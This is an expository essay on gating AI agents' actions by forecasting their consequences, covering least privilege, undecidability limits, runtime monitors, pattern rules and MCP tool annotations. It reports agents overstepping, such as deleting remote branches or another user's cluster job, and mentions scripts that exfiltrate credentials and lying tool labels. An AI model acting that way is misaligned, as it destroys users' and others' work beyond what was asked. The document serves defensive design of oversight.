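# Predicting what an AI agent's action will cause before permitting it

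## Deciding permission by what an action will cause

In impact-based authorization, a component called the gate permits or refuses each of an AI agent's actions according to the action's predicted consequences. The more familiar method is to list the operations the agent may perform. Several proposals from 2026 are impact-based. Some assess an action by the loss it could leave behind, and others let an action run unattended only if its effects would be easy to reverse. In both cases, before the action runs, the gate needs a forecast of what the action will do in the current state of the world.

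### Agents, tool calls and shell commands

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that combine large language models with tools, credentials and an objective, and choose actions to pursue that objective. A language model alone only produces text, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains how tool calls turn that text into actions. The software hosting the model gives it descriptions of the available tools, such as one that searches a mailbox or one that edits a file. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The host executes the request and returns the result, which the model can use to choose its next step.

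A shell gives an agent a far wider range of actions than its other tools do. It runs whatever programs are named in a line of text, so the agent can do nearly anything a person at the keyboard could. The consequences of a shell command are also unusually hard to predict from its text. A call to a file-editing tool contains the change itself, but a shell command often contains little more than the name of a program. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the code this program invokes may read a password or delete data without any sign of it in the command.

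### Permission without a forecast

Ordinary access control decides whether to permit an action without predicting what it will cause. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a door where a guard checks whether a person has authority to enter. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The more general definition that Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote for US federal agencies also bases the decision on who is acting, on which object, with which operation, and sometimes on surrounding conditions. A permission therefore pairs an operation with an object, such as "write" with "this repository", but does not describe what the writing will do.

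The main rule for granting such permissions is the principle of least privilege, which comes from the same 1975 paper. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly so that a program that makes an error can damage only what it has access to.

Applying least privilege requires knowing what the job needs, and nobody fully knows that for an open-ended task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. With one common kind of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be too narrow if the next task were to repair a broken build. In *Accelerating the Adoption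 of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be predictable at deployment. A later NIST post, *Back to the Future*, warns that agents with broad instructions try several routes to a goal, and that with broad access they can delete whole datasets or codebases on the way.

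An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this makes least privilege feasible for each task, and adds that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential it never received. Forecasting an action's effects cannot guarantee this. But the permissions are calculated at the start, and the agent may discover subgoals during execution that the task text did not mention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for an agent's scope to adjust as the task evolves.

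Even a permission fitted perfectly to a task can allow harmful actions. An agent repairing a build needs write access to the repository, which lets it fix one line or delete every test. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) make the related point in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. Asking the user each time is a weak remedy because users stop reading the prompts. In Anthropic's coding agent, users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

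### Forecast, measure, compare

Impact-based authorization brings the consequences into the decision in three steps. Suppose an agent proposes action *a* while the world is in state *s*. The first step is the forecast, *F(a, s)*: the set of effects that *a* will have in *s*. An effect is any change to files, accounts, other systems or people, and it includes the disclosure of information. The second step assigns those effects an impact, *I*, which is how much they matter under the policy in force. In the third step the gate compares the impact with a limit, *L*, and also makes a scope judgment, which is the decision whether the effects fall within what the user asked for or agreed to. The rule is then:

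> Permit *a* in *s* if *I(F(a, s)) ≤ L* and every effect in *F(a, s)* is within the scope of the user's request.

A gate makes a false allow when it permits an action it should have stopped, and a false block when it stops an action it should have permitted.

The measuring step can be quite simple. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which concerns the automatic repair of server failures, scores each proposed repair by

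*RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a))*,

where *B(a)* is the estimated reach of the action, *B_max* is the largest reach among the candidate repairs in the current incident, and *r(a)* is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily that type of action can be undone. The values of *r* come from 30 hand-labelled recovery records: 0.90 for rolling back a configuration, 0.10 for a restart. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator sets, the repair runs automatically, and otherwise a person reviews it. Take two repairs that each have half the maximum reach. The rollback scores 0.95 and the restart 0.55, so with a threshold of 0.8 only the rollback runs unattended. The formula has an odd property, however. When there is only one candidate, *B(a)* equals *B_max* and the score collapses to *r(a)*, whatever the action's actual reach. It ranks alternatives better than it measures harm.

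*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures an action's impact as the loss that remains after refunds, cancellations and other forms of recovery. Nobody knows that loss beforehand, so the gate charges a cautious estimate of it against a budget. In the paper's simulated purchasing department, an order loses 25% of its value on average, but the gate charges 52%, a level the loss stays below 95% of the time. An order for $15,000 therefore uses $7,800 of the budget. The gate keeps a running total of these charges and refuses any order that would take it past $250,000. The running total matters because agents can exceed the limit together while each stays within its own spending cap. This happened under the comparison system when a price alert led fifty simulated agents to buy at the same time, and their combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit.

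Disclosure accumulates across actions in the same way. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email. Each action is permissible on its own, but doing one after the other can cause a data breach. The state *s* therefore has to include what the agent has already done.

Predicting an action's effect doesn't settle whether to permit it, because the user may not have authorised a low-impact action and may have wanted a destructive one. Errico notes that deleting database records may be exactly what the user wanted if the request was to "clean up my test data". In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project), and the agent issued a delete for branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones.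 Even a perfect forecast that the remote branches would disappear would not have settled whether the user had agreed to it. In most of the false allows that Anthropic examined, its classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action, so better forecasting would not have fixed those cases.

Some actions don't need all three steps. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are low in criticality and easy to reverse. Anthropic's system allows file reads without running the classifier.

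### One command in two workspaces

The clearest example of what the forecast depends on comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues, who use it to motivate an experiment with trial runs. A user asks a coding agent to remove the build artifacts (the files a compiler generates from source code) and recompile the project. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`.

Make is a standard program for building software. It looks in the current folder for a file named Makefile, which lists named targets and the commands to run for each. The first half of the line runs the commands under the target "clean". The second half, after `&&`, runs only if the first succeeds. It runs the default target, which normally compiles the project. By convention, "clean" removes only generated files, but nothing enforces this.

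In one workspace, the Makefile's clean target deletes the folder `build/`. The forecast is that the generated files will disappear and the compiler will then produce them again. The gate should permit the command because it has almost no impact and the user asked for exactly this.

In the other workspace, the clean target deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the project's history. The forecast is now that the command will destroy both the code and the local history that could restore it. The loss is permanent unless a copy exists on another machine. The user didn't ask for this, so the command fails on impact and scope, and the gate should refuse it.

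A gate that decides from the request and the command alone must give the same answer in both workspaces, because both inputs are identical. Permitting the command is a false allow in the second workspace, and refusing it is a false block in the first. A more capable model in the gate would not help, because the input lacks the information that separates the two cases. The forecast is therefore a function of the state *s* as well as the action *a*, and a forecaster that reads the Makefile is using *s*.

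It is harder to say how much of the state the forecaster would have to read. The Makefile may call a script, which may call a compiled program, and whether the deletion is permanent depends on a backup stored elsewhere. The state can also change, since a colleague can edit the Makefile after the forecast and before the command runs. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) stress in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that a decision justified at one stage may no longer hold when the action takes place. Their specification calls for denial or a fresh decision if anything relevant has changed.

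### What a usable forecast contains

"This command may be dangerous" is a forecast of a sort, but a gate can do little with it. To apply the rule, the gate needs particulars that it can set against a limit and a request. For the two workspaces they would look like this:

| Particular | Workspace where "clean" deletes the source | Workspace where "clean" deletes build files |
|---|---|---|
| Things affected | `src/` and `.git/` | `build/` |
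| Owner | The user and anyone else with work in the project | The user |
| Amount | All source code and the whole local history | Generated files only |
| Who receives information | Nobody | Nobody |
| When the effect occurs | At once | At once |
| Whether it can be undone | Only from a copy elsewhere | Yes, by compiling again |
| Certainty | High, once the forecaster has read the Makefile | High, once the forecaster has read the Makefile |

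Ownership mattered in a case Anthropic reports, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. When the exact amount an action will affect can't be predicted, an upper bound may still be possible. *Faramesh* (2026) sketches a gate whose policies set thresholds on an upper bound for an action's side effects, such as the money at stake. Timing matters because a command can do nothing visible today but arrange for a program to run at the next startup.

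According to Waghmare and Sufi, an effect can be undone exactly only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. A backup satisfies at most the first condition. It cannot reverse disclosure, and restoring it can erase work that a colleague has done since. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that undo should be described by its consequences, because reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out.

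The last particular, certainty, changes how the gate should treat all the others. Mohammadi's cautious charge is one way to account for doubt. Waghmare and Sufi put any call their system does not recognise in the worst class. Errico would suspend an unclear action until more information arrives. These policies place very different burdens on the user, but none of them can work unless the forecast includes an accurate measure of its own reliability.

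Forecasting a command's effects also differs from forecasting its output, the text it returns to the agent. The output may show none of the effects. A successful deletion often prints nothing, and a build can print a normal-looking log after destroying something. Wu, Chen and colleagues report a script, supposedly a check of a project's software dependencies, that read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside addresses. It changed no files, so comparing the folder before and after would not have revealed this either. Output becomes an effect when it discloses something. If a command prints a password, the password enters the agent's working text and can be sent wherever that text is sent.

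The forecast can come from several sources. Fixed rules can match a command against known patterns. The acting agent, which proposed the action and is trying to finish the task, can state what it expects to happen. A separate classifier can judge the proposal, and a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from its history and a proposed action, can describe the expected result. The alternative is a trial run, which executes the action on an isolated copy of the environment so that its effects can be inspected before deciding whether to keep them. This replaces prediction with observation for effects inside the copy, but discarding the copy can't undo effects outside it, such as a sent email.

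## Whether forecasting an action is as hard as the task

One objection to impact-based authorization is that it asks too much of the forecaster. If predicting an action takes as much ability as the agent's own work, the gate needs a forecaster as capable as the agent, and nothing simpler could supervise it. The argument goes as follows:

1. The gate needs to know every effect of the action above some size.
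2. Those effects depend on the code that the action invokes and on the current state of the world.
3. Knowing the code and the state well enough takes the same knowledge as the task itself.
4. A forecaster good enough for the gate could therefore do the task.

The command `make clean` deletes generated files in one workspace and the whole project in another, which supports the claim about code and state. The rest is less certain, partly because "hard" can mean several things. A forecast may take too much computation even for someone who has all the facts. It may depend on a fact that the forecaster lacks and can't compute, such as the contents of a file on another machine. Or it may take skill in the subject, as when only someone who understands billing would see that a change will charge customers twice.

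### What no program can predict

The best-known limit on computation is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that reads a program's text, runs H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

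The same limit applies to effects. For any program P that leaves the folder `src/` alone, a script can run P and then delete `src/`. The script deletes the folder if and only if P halts, so a gate that could always determine whether a script deletes `src/` could solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. No program can answer such a question correctly in every case. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `rm`.

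An action's running time is also one of its effects, because the action occupies a machine until it finishes. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026), a study of how attackers can exploit world models, gives the example of a short script that computes the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. A world model that has memorised the correct answer may forecast that the script will print it within thirty seconds. When the researchers ran the script, it had not finished after an hour.

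Some questions about even ordinary permission systems are undecidable. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied whether sharing a file could later let a right to it reach somebody untrustworthy. Their model is a table with a row for each user or process, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands check whether certain rights are present and, if so, add or remove rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. A right can leak if some sequence of commands would put it in a cell that did not have it before.

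They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. Their proof builds a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, out of permissions. Each square of the tape becomes a subject in the table, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the squares in order. The symbol on a square is a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject at the machine's position, and each move of the machine becomes a command. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will.

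The question becomes decidable if nobody can create new users or objects, but it is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change, a class they considered unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in one of the proofs about that class.

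### Why an overestimate can be enough

These theorems rule out a method that gives the exact answer in every case. Harrison and colleagues explained that this does not make any particular case hard, and they compared their result with one about grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but any grammar that passes a test called LR(k) is unambiguous, though one that fails may be unambiguous too. Most programming languages have grammars that pass. Harrison and colleagues wanted an equally useful test for permission systems but did not find one.

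A gate can use a one-sided test of this kind. The forecaster produces a set *U(a, s)* that contains every effect the action will have, and perhaps some that it won't. If adding effects never lowers the impact, the true impact is at most *I(U(a, s))*, so the gate can apply its usual rule with *U(a, s)* in place of the exact set *F(a, s)*.

If *U* contains every effect, forecast errors can cause false blocks but not false allows. For the script that runs P and then deletes `src/`, the forecaster does not need to determine whether P stops. It reports that the script may delete `src/`, and the gate blocks the action. Program analysts do this systematically with abstract interpretation, which follows every branch a program might take and tracks a range of possible values for each variable.

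The gate can sometimes guarantee an upper bound by enforcing it. If it kills any command after sixty seconds, the command uses at most sixty seconds of computing time, and nobody has to predict when it would have finished. But the forecaster must then account for the interruption. Imgrund and colleagues point out that a script can give a calculation a fixed time limit and choose its next action based on whether the calculation finished.

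Upper bounds can be very loose. It is always correct to predict that an action will do no more than the agent's account has permission to do, but a gate that relied on this bound would gain nothing over ordinary permissions. A forecast is therefore useful only to the extent that it improves on this bound. Reading the Makefile in the harmless workspace narrows the possible deletions from everything the account can reach to `build/`. If the Makefile calls a compiled program that the forecaster can't analyse, the bound widens again. Undecidability guarantees that some harmless programs will get loose bounds, but we can't infer from it how common they are among the commands agents run.

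### Predicting a move and choosing one

Predicting the result of a given action is different from choosing which action to take, so the last step of the argument, that a good forecaster could do the task, doesn't follow. For example, a program that knows the rules of chess can predict the board after any legal move but may still play terribly.

Research on automated planning makes the difference precise. A common notation, STRIPS, describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and postconditions, which are the facts it makes true or false. The planner must find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to a goal. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete. The problem is this hard even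 when the planner knows every fact, nothing happens by chance, and each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. With *n* facts there can be 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

Following a given plan is much easier. Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, use the example of a robot in a hall between two rooms. Room A has a payphone and room B has an electric outlet. The robot has coins, a nearly empty battery and some news for its owner. Charging fills an empty battery but damages a full one. Here is a six-action plan with its predicted results:

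| Action | Robot's place | Battery | Coins | Owner informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Hall | Nearly empty | Yes | No |
| Go to room A | Room A | Nearly empty | Yes | No |
| Telephone | Room A | Nearly empty | No | Yes |
| Return to hall | Hall | Nearly empty | No | Yes |
| Go to room B | Room B | Nearly empty | No | Yes |
| Charge | Room B | Full | No | Yes |
| Return to hall | Hall | Full | No | Yes |

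Filling in each row requires checking the row above once and the rules once. If the robot went back and charged again, the same procedure would predict a damaged battery. The robot has six kinds of action, so a blind search for this plan could involve 6⁶, or 46,656, sequences of six actions. A good planner would skip most of them, but Bylander's result makes it unlikely that any planner has a shortcut for every problem.

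How much easier prediction is than the task itself depends on which consequences the gate must predict. A chess program can predict the next board without knowing whether the move loses the game. Harrison and colleagues observed the same contrast in their permission tables, where checking whether a given command immediately leaks a right is easy, but whether the right can ever leak is undecidable. If a policy counts everything an action makes possible later, the forecaster has to search through future actions much as a planner does.

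Prediction can even be harder than planning when the order of events isn't fixed. Suppose two uncoordinated processes control the robot, one running the telephone errand and the other the charging errand. Their six actions can interleave in 20 ways. If the robot leaves for room B first, the instruction to go from the hall to room A fails, and in some orders the robot never makes the call. Nebel and Bäckström proved that deciding whether a given fact can result from such a set of events is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is NP-complete even when each event only replaces one fact with another, although finding the shortest plan is easy in that case. A gate must judge whatever the agent proposes, while a planner needs only one sequence that works and can avoid complicated arrangements.

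This situation is common on computers. Imgrund and colleagues describe a script that starts three background processes, each of which writes one letter to the same channel, and then reads what arrives. The order of the letters depends on how the operating system schedules the processes. A later command that depends on the letters could be harmless in most orders and malicious in one.

The forecaster can avoid searching through orders by using an upper bound, which is a list of everything that any of the robot's six actions could do in any state. But the list can include effects that no order would produce. Here it includes a damaged battery, because charging sometimes damages the battery. The two errands contain only one charge, and the battery starts nearly empty, so no order of these actions can damage it, and a gate that used the list would block a harmless plan.

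Chance removes much of the remaining advantage. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give the example of building a sandcastle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The plan "dig, dig, build" produces a moat with probability 3/4, so the castle gets built with probability

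> 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

Two facts, moat and castle, give only four states to track, but *n* facts can give 2ⁿ. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given plan's chance of success exceeds a threshold is PP-complete. A typical problem in this class is deciding whether more than half of the possible true/false assignments to a logical formula's variables make it true. Finding a good short plan belongs to a class that is probably harder still, but no known method solves either problem quickly in every case.

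An estimate is often enough for a gate. Simulating one run of such a plan is easy, so the gate can simulate many runs and count the bad outcomes. This works poorly for rare disasters. If an action deletes a database once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 simulated runs have about a 90% chance of showing no deletion.

### Facts the task doesn't need

All these results assume that the forecaster knows the rules and the starting state, but it often doesn't. Imgrund and colleagues describe a script meant to clear build files from a folder whose location is stored in the variable `GITHUB_WORKSPACE`. GitHub's build servers normally set this variable, and the forecaster assumes that it exists. On the agent's machine it is unset, so the path starts at the root of the disk, and the script deletes the contents of `/bin`, which holds basic system programs. Printing the variable would have corrected the forecast,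 but more computation wouldn't have.

Other facts are harder to obtain. The same researchers mention `-A`, an option added in a recent version of the disk-usage program `du`. A model trained before that version cannot know what the option does unless it can read the manual on the machine. Nobody can look up the order in which the operating system will schedule three processes.

The agent can often do its task without these facts, because it can try something and correct its mistakes. A coding agent repairing a broken build runs the compiler, reads the error, edits a file and runs the compiler again. It has to respond to the error but doesn't have to predict it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recalls the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by responding to what it perceives.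 A gate that must decide before the first run can't use the result of that run, unless it tries the action on a copy of the system.

The gate must also account for effects that make no difference to the task. Suppose a project's tests send a message to every address in a settings file, and somebody has left real customers' addresses there. The agent can repair the build and see every test pass without finding out about the messages. To predict them, a forecaster would have to know what is in the settings file, which the agent didn't need to open to repair the build.

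This difficulty is related to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to reason about actions in formal logic and found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 100,000 statements. STRIPS avoids these statements by assuming that any fact an action's postconditions do not mention stays as it was. This is convenient for a planner but risky for a gate, because the gate will miss any effect that the description leaves out. If the description of `make clean` mentions only `build/`, the gate will predict that `src/` stays unchanged, even if the Makefile deletes files there.

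The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. Suppose one of three servers, A, B or C, must always handle payments, and an agent shuts down A. Payments will move to B or C, but the rule doesn't determine which, and perhaps only B can carry the load. In Bylander's basic model, actions have no indirect effects, and planning is easy if no action has preconditions. He then added rules for inferring indirect effects and an order of preference for ambiguous cases, such as the choice between B and C. With these additions, planning is PSPACE-complete, even if actions have no preconditions and each makes only one direct change.

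### Whether a capable agent already has the forecast

There is also an argument in the opposite direction. If an agent is good enough at its work, it may already have the knowledge that a forecast needs. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of a chain of subgoals or a choice between such chains. Let *n* be the greatest length of chain it can handle, and let *δ* be its failure rate: for every goal up to that length, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, it is possible to calculate an estimate *P̂* with

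> |*P̂ − P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, the agent might have 100 tries at an action that sometimes opens a door. It can aim for the door to open at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the likelier one. If its choice switches when *k* is around 30, the action must open the door about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the agent's world model. The more reliable the agent is and the longer the chains of goals it can handle, the more accurate the model must be.

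The theorem depends on strong assumptions: there are finitely many states, the probabilities never change, the agent sees the whole state, and it never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves versions for agents that see only part of the state and for agents that choose at random. Both results also require that every state can be reached from every other state. If `make clean` destroys the only copy of a project, no sequence of actions can restore it, so neither result applies to worlds with irreversible losses, which are the losses a gate most needs to prevent.

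We also learn little from the theorem about facts that are irrelevant to an agent's goals, because the theorem's agent must do well on goals that involve every state. A real coding agent has to make programs work, but may have no goal that depends on who receives messages from the tests. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents in complex environments often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever their goals do not involve. They prove that if goals can be any length, then for any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal agent that acts only on the current state will fail at least that often on some goal. They replace the general guarantee with one for individual transitions on which the agent has proved reliable. Their test requires the transition's true probability as an input, so it suits known steps, such as submitting a checkout form, better than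 side effects nobody has thought of.

Cifuentes also points out that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In software, one such goal is "the screen shows that all tests passed." An agent can achieve it perfectly while knowing nothing about effects that never appear on the screen.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem can allow an agent to miss rare effects. With *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.5 can be off by at most 0.075, which is a useful bound. If the probability is 0.001, the estimate can be off by as much as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand deletion as impossible and still be well within the bound.

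Richens and colleagues tested their method on a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the average error of the recovered models still fell as the agents learned to handle longer chains. This makes the result more credible for imperfect agents, but the average error can be low even when the error is large for the one transition that deletes the data. They also proved that agents that look only one step ahead need not have a world model.

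An agent may also have the knowledge without being able to report it. The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a world model from the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues caution that it does not show that the agent uses such a model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. The aspects it leaves out may be the ones a gate has to check.

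### What a gate can enforce without looking ahead

If forecasting is so difficult, a gate could instead monitor the agent and stop it when it is about to do something forbidden. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what such a monitor can achieve. It can halt a program based on the program's steps so far and its next step, but it has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

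Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite point and can't be repaired afterward. One example is "Send no message after reading a file." To enforce it, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program when it next tries to send a message. Monitors that can also suppress or insert individual actions can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties.

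A message reveals a password if the message would have been different had the password been different. A monitor cannot determine this from one run of the program, because it depends on what would have happened in other runs. A ban on leaking information is therefore not a safety property. Schneider observes that a stricter policy is always a safe substitute, and that the strictest one forbids everything. The monitor can, for example, ban all messages after any file has been read, but it will then block harmless messages too.

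For many other effects, monitoring is an alternative to forecasting. Schneider's steps can be as small as a single memory access. A gate that receives only the command `make clean && make` must predict what the Makefile will do, but a monitor that checks each file operation can stop the program when it tries to delete something in `src/`. The monitor may still act too late to prevent some damage, since each earlier deletion may have looked acceptable by itself. If the policy limits total damage, the monitor can stop the program at the limit, but it can't determine in advance that the command shouldn't be run at all.

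Schneider's theorem does not limit gates that forecast, because he excluded tools that analyse a program's code to learn about its possible runs. He left open how much more those tools could enforce. A forecaster that reads the Makefile is such a tool, and it is useful because of the additional information it gains.

### How much of the subject the forecaster must know

How much skill a forecast takes depends on how the policy describes effects. Suppose an agent changes forty lines in a hospital's program for calculating drug doses. It takes no medical knowledge to predict that the edit will alter one file, send nothing to anyone and be easy to reverse. Predicting that the new version will double the dose for small children takes much of the knowledge of pharmacology and programming needed to write the change correctly. The simpler forecast may be enough to decide whether to permit the edit,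 but deciding whether to put the program into use requires the harder one, unless the policy treats every change to the dose calculation as high-impact and requires consulting a pharmacist.

The original argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. A forecaster must know what determines the effects that the policy counts, or enough to put a useful upper bound on them. This may be much less than the task requires, because the forecaster doesn't have to find a solution and can ignore effects that the policy doesn't count. But it may also include facts that the agent never needed, such as whose addresses are in a settings file or whether a backup exists. A gate can be less capable than the agent it supervises and still forecast well enough, provided that it can read the relevant code and state. If it can't, setting an upper bound high enough to be safe will make it block some actions that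 the policy would allow.

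## Fixed rules as the forecaster

The simplest forecaster is a fixed rule, such as "commands that begin with `ls` only list files." The rule's author predicts once, in advance, what a whole class of actions will do. The gate then only checks whether each proposed action belongs to that class.

Reuse makes rules fast and cheap, and nothing the agent reads can change them. But the author has to forecast without seeing the state in which the action will run. Suppose the author stores one set of effects, *R(c)*, for every action in a class *c*. To be a safe upper bound, the set must satisfy

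> *F(a, s) ⊆ R(c)* for every action *a* in *c* and every state *s* in which the agent might propose it.

A rule for `ls` needs only a very short list of effects, but a rule for `make` has to list nearly everything the agent's account can do. People who write these rules usually list the typical effects instead of the possible ones, which causes false allows whenever the two differ.

### Patterns, lists and limits

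Some rules match the text of a command against forbidden patterns, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the disk. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 22 hand-picked patterns on 549 shell commands. The patterns caught only 38 of the 220 dangerous commands, though they blocked none of the 329 safe ones. Patterns forecast well for actions their author anticipated, but many different commands can have the same effect, so a list of forbidden text will miss some of them. On a collection of published exploit scripts, which tend to repeat the same destructive phrases, the patterns' scores imply a detection rate of about 70%.

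A list of read-only tools is its author's forecast that those tools will change nothing. The gate allows them and either stops everything else or asks for confirmation. Leaving a harmless tool off the list therefore causes a false block, unlike gaps in a list of forbidden text, which cause false allows when a harmful command is missing.

Limits on typed parameters are more precise. A refund tool might take an order number and an amount, and its owner might set a ceiling of $100. The rule's forecast is that one call will pay out at most $100, and the server can make this true by rejecting anything larger. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which servers offer tools to agents. Its specification page *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate every input and gives "value out of range" as an example of an error to return.

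The ceiling limits each call separately, so the gate also needs a running total. The forecast also depends on the parameter keeping its meaning. If the owner wrote the ceiling as 10,000 cents and a later version of the tool takes the amount in dollars, the same rule permits a refund of $10,000.

### Labels from a tool's maker

The author of a rule can also be the maker of the tool. MCP lets a server attach labels, called annotations, that describe how each tool behaves. These labels could reach a great many agents: according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. The current version of the protocol dates from July 28, 2026, and Model Context Protocol maintainers plan the next for March 30, 2027. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations, so the definitions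 in the previous schema, from Model Context Protocol (2025), still apply. Four of the annotations concern effects:

| Annotation | What the maker declares by setting it to true | Value if the maker sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (false means that it only adds things) | True |
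| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The second and third matter only for tools that are not read-only. The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client, the software that connects the agent to the server, should assume that an unlabelled tool can change or destroy things, have additional effects each time it runs, and reach the outside world.

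*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) gives an example of how a client could use each label. It could skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, retry an idempotent call that failed, and check the output of an open-world tool for untrusted content. In practice, many servers ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

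Even an accurate label leaves out much of the information a gate needs. Deleting a file can be idempotent, since a second attempt removes nothing more, but the first attempt still destroys the file. Sending an email only adds a message, so the maker of an email tool could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false, even though nobody can unsend it. A read-only tool can still disclose a password. None of the four labels shows how much an action affects, who owns what it affects, or whether anyone can undo the effect.

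A label also covers every call to a tool, however different the calls are. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool, `execute_sql`, that runs any database query the agent writes, including one that creates a table, deletes one customer's row or drops an entire dataset. An honest maker has to label the tool destructive, so a gate that relies on the label will treat a harmless lookup the same way as a query that drops the dataset. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering annotations that could be set at runtime.

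The bigger problem is that the maker may be lying. A server can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes the user's files, and nothing in the protocol prevents it. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Under the older schema, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. When the annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

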